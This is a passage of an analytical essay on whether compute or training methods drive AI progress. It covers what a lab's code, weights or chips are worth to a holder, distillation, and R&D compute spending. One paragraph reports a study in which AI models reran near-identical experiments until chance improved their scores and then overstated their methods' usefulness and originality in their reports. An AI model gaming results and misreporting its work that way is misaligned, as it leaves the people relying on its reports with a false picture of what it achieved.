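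Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic has spent accordingly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals cover more than any single training run.

### Google DeepMind's two explanations

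Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The model scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and more organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The index had otherwise risen at a steady rate. The company saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

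This is compatible with Kaplan's account, because Kaplan described the growth of capabilities over several years, while Google DeepMind was explaining why one model stood above a trend. Better methods could produce most of a steady rise, and an unusually large training run could lift a single model above it. "Organizational investment" is also hard to classify. If it means more researchers working on the model, some of what they produced was presumably better methods.

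By the end of November the company's emphasis had changed. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the Gemini 4 series (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). These systems help to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Most of this work would count as better methods, but generating data isn't an improvement in training code, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figures for how much each contributed.

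### What the companies have at stake

All of these companies have an interest in how their models are seen. Kaplan's statement about algorithms also promotes Anthropic's skill. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a low compute figure makes that belief seem well founded.

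There are still reasons to take the figure seriously. McCandlish used it to argue that regulation starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. If Anthropic had invented the figure for its own convenience, it would probably have chosen a different one. Pachocki likewise accepted that OpenAI's losses would tell competitors where it stands.

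The companies' policy proposals affect what they measure. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss, and to stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that such a limit would not account for reinforcement learning and might push companies to rely on it more, which would carry its own risks. He adds that a company could change its model's loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur.

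Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve along with these objections. The curve falls over time, like OpenAI's. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, and a lower loss at one company doesn't mean its models predict text better.

Details of the methods remain secret. Outside researchers got access to some of them for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain about what it meant.

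## What the code is worth to someone who obtains it

Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that at least one leading laboratory thinks its methods would be valuable to a rival. Compute could still explain most of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because an asset's value to a company depends on what the company already has. The ownership reading is the stronger claim that the code is worth more to its holder than the weights or the chips would be.

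### Code, weights or chips

Suppose that in March 2023 one person had received GPT-4's weights, another its training code, and a third enough chips to train it.

Someone who obtained GPT-4's weights could have used the model that day, given a machine with enough memory. The machine might be expensive (Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights would fill the memory of about twenty H100 chips), but it costs far less than a training run. To run the weights, they would also have needed a description of the network, which is part of the training code. They would still have lacked the optimizer settings and training text needed to train a better model.

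Someone who obtained the code would have had no model to use until they finished a training run. An H100-class chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run job, so GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 16 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the run would cost $24 million to $48 million. It would also have required trillions of tokens of text.

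The third person could have started immediately with public code, because EleutherAI and Meta had released programs for training large models by then. Ten thousand H100s could have performed as much computation as GPT-4's training used in about 67 days, though the resulting model would probably have been worse than GPT-4. Chip owners can also earn money without a leading model by renting out their chips. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

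Better code multiplies the compute its owner already has, so someone with no chips gets nothing from it. A recipe three times as efficient is worth about as much as another $20 million of chips to a company with $10 million of them, and another $20 billion to a company with $10 billion. Improvements that work better at larger scale favour the large company even more.

| | Useful at once for | Still missing | How it loses value |
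|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | running and fine-tuning the model | the means to train a better one | free models catch up in about a year |
| Training code | nothing, without chips and text | chips, text, experienced staff | newer recipes need roughly a third of the compute each year |
| Chips | training with public code, or renting out | unpublished methods, text | the industry buys 2.5 times as much computing power each year |

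The weights lose value fastest. Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to be widely available in less than a year, and its *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity tasks in October 2026. GPT-4's weights would be worth very little today, since anyone can download a better model.

Training code and chips both lose value relative to newer ones, at similar rates. The 2024 regression on past models implies that a recipe left unchanged for a year needs 2.8 times as much compute as a new one to get the same result. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a cluster's size relative to the industry's quarterly purchases falls to 40% of its current level in a year. But the cluster can still do as much work as before, and it can run next year's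 code.

### Two months for EleutherAI, two weeks for Meta

We can use GPT-3 to estimate how much time training code saves a follower. OpenAI described the network and its settings in a 2020 paper but did not release the training code, training text or weights. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, released the smaller GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. That May, Meta released OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3. Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied nine GPT-3-like models, estimated how much sooner these two would have appeared if OpenAI had published its code.

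Cottier estimated that having GPT-3's source code would have saved EleutherAI two months, with a 90% interval of one to six. The group had started its code repository in December 2020 and worked on it regularly for more than a year. Cottier reasoned that the source code would have saved a significant part of that time, but not all of it, because EleutherAI had to adapt its program to its own hardware.

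Meta's logbook for OPT covers about 11 weeks, and Meta's team was larger and more experienced than EleutherAI's. Cottier estimated the saving for Meta at two weeks, with an interval of one to six weeks. The two estimates are similar relative to project length, since two months is about 14% of EleutherAI's 14 months and two weeks is about 18% of Meta's 11 weeks.

He also estimated the value of the settings that OpenAI did publish. His own guess was that finding good settings takes 35% of the compute cost of a project like GPT-3, while a researcher at an industry laboratory told him it was perhaps 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own:

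0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 16%

Cottier then halved this because followers could have borrowed settings from other published models. That left a saving of 8%, or about $440,000 for a copy of GPT-3. EleutherAI did reuse GPT-3's settings, saying that a search of its own was intractable at 20 billion parameters.

These are Cottier's informed guesses, all with wide intervals. They also cover less than the ownership reading needs, because GPT-3's method was already public and the missing code would only have saved engineering time. Even so, a delay of two weeks to two months is short compared with the roughly two years between GPT-3 and the first open models of its size. Cottier thought a lack of compute and talent held followers back more than missing code did. He was 90% confident that publishing such code late would speed up the top developers by no more than a month, because they already had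 equivalent programs.

### How quickly others reuse a method

Reasoning models are a more recent test. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 and published little about its method. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and offers a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. According to the same essay, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months despite limited public information. Knowing that something is possible can be worth a good deal by itself, because others then know where to spend their effort.

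After DeepSeek published R1's recipe and weights, others needed very little compute to distil it into their own models. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter network on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-2 used and about a five-thousandth of R1's own compute. The low figure depends on a good starting model. DeepSeek's own distilled versions began with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens.

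People can also use published training methods without having any model weights. Muon went from a hobbyists' competition in October 2024 to the frontier-scale DeepSeek-V4. The two researchers who compared seven years of training code could rebuild every recipe from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 because the developers had described them openly. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), a method from January 2026, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Within the year, an independent researcher used it in *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to improve a GPT training script.

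A follower still loses time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to do its own training run, and if that took three months, the rival would have had three more months to advance.

### Secrets against a larger cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that within a few years the algorithmic breakthroughs then under development would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He meant reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model learns by playing against itself) and synthetic data (training text that models write), which he expected to get AI past a shortage of human-written text.

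He gave a lower estimate for ordinary progress, putting the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. Over the 49 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, that rate gives an A of about 110 and accounts for 34% of the gap, close to the result from the 2024 regression.

The same rates show how far ahead a laboratory must be before its methods are worth as much as a larger cluster:

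| Yearly gain from methods | Lead worth a 10× cluster | Lead worth a 100× cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (the 2024 regression) | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 3.2× (Aschenbrenner) | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, recent models) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Leads of that length are rare among serious competitors. If a rival is seven months behind entirely because its methods are worse, the leader's recipe is worth a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in compute. That would be very valuable to a company with large data centers, but it's well below a factor of ten.

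Events have partly supported Aschenbrenner. Reinforcement learning did produce a breakthrough, and Epoch AI describes reasoning models as being, on some benchmarks, as big an improvement as the Transformer. The modest training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models also fits his view. He was less right about how long such a method would stay exclusive, since competitors to o1 appeared within months.

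A secret can also be worth more to one company than to another. In one of the statistical studies, efficiency differed up to 61-fold between developers, so the least efficient might gain more from a good training recipe than from ten times as many chips. The ownership reading is therefore true of a company with a large cluster and poor methods, but not of a company that is only a few months behind or of anyone without a cluster.

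Epoch AI similarly doubts that companies with about a tenth of a leader's compute can make up the difference by copying the leader's ideas. The leader can also copy theirs, especially when they publish, and researchers move in both directions.

### What it costs to find a few lines

The cost of copying a method is a poor guide to the cost of discovering it. Denain and Wu estimate how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to the final training runs of released models, and how much went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

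| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on what a follower could save. A company that knew exactly what to do and needed no experiments could have trained OpenAI's released models for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a follower would still have to generate its own synthetic data. The figures are also in dollars. Experiments often leave chips idle between jobs, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

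MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies some way behind the frontier and could learn from the leaders, yet they too spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, which fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Excluding MiniMax's video models from the final runs lowers its share to about 12% and removes most of the difference, although that figure is too low because the total still includes video research.

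A short training recipe can take a lot of computing to find. Hugging Face spent more than 200,000 H100-hours on the experiments behind FineVision, a mixture of training data for models that read both images and text. At $3 an hour, that search cost more than $600,000, and its result was essentially a list of datasets and proportions. The company later gave an AI agent 11,000 H100-hours to look for a better mixture, with the model and the training code fixed, and the average score rose from 58.8% to 62.8%. The second search used about an eighteenth of the chip time, but it could start from everything the first had found.

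Learning which public idea to use is sometimes the expensive part. In 2019, Google published multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Epoch AI notes that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and that its benefits became clear only as models grew. Someone who obtained a leading laboratory's code would learn which of thousands of published ideas had worked in tests at a scale few others can afford.

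AI systems may eventually make the search cheaper. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this by asking two models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which neither had seen. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then overstated the usefulness and originality of their methods in their reports.

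Owen and Bye then tried newer models whose training text probably described SDPO. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Even when given the full paper, Fable 5 fell short of the original. For these models a correct description wasn't enough, so working code would have had some value beyond the published idea. The test covers only one method, though, and the independent researcher who used SDPO to train Qwen3 evidently got it running.

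### Research compute and the next method

Someone who obtains a laboratory's code gets the methods the laboratory was using when the code was copied. To keep up, they must find the methods that come next, which requires people and chips.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

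Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that ruling out training compute leaves research compute as a possible cause. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes the work of AI systems. To double the pace of progress with labor alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labor, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. Doubling both labor and research compute would have the same effect. A company whose researchers start producing more ideas therefore has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. If Anthropic raised both inputs in proportion, labor would account for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44% to AI assistance and 36% to research compute.

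The calculation assumes Anthropic increased its research compute as much as Tadepalli thinks it should have. If chips were scarce or training runs had priority, the increase would have been smaller and AI's contribution larger. Davidson (2026) had earlier interpreted the same evidence, in *Updates from METR report*, as showing that more labor roughly doubled the pace without running into a compute shortage. If Tadepalli is right, there was no shortage because research compute grew along with labor. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later.

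Under Greenblatt's formula, a follower with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's research compute would make progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's pace. A perfect copy of the leader's code would therefore only briefly bring the follower level. The leader would pull ahead again unless the follower kept learning of its new methods.

### Learning from a model's answers

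Distillation lets a company gain from a rival's work without the rival's code, weights or chips. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, according to Denain and Wu. Epoch AI estimates that these could have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times what distilling R1 required.

DeepSeek's smallest distilled model has 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2. According to Epoch AI, it scores 83.9% on the MATH test, about twice the original GPT-4's score. This is because it learned from a far stronger teacher model, started from a model trained with over a hundred times GPT-2's compute, and reasons at length before each answer. On GPQA's science questions it scores only 33.8%, while its teacher, R1, scores 71.5%.

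The gains in broad ability are smaller. Ai2's fully open Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Based on this and similar cases, Epoch guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it.

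It is uncertain how much of China's progress this explains. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, thinks data on the scale of MiniMax's could meaningfully improve post-training, but he says broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

The spending figures also suggest that distillation is only part of the explanation. If copying answers were nearly sufficient, MiniMax and Z.ai would have little reason to spend most of their R&D compute on other work, though some of that money may have gone into producing data from rival models. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that Chinese companies have stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier mainly because the difference in total compute hasn't changed much either. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said the distance may be growing.
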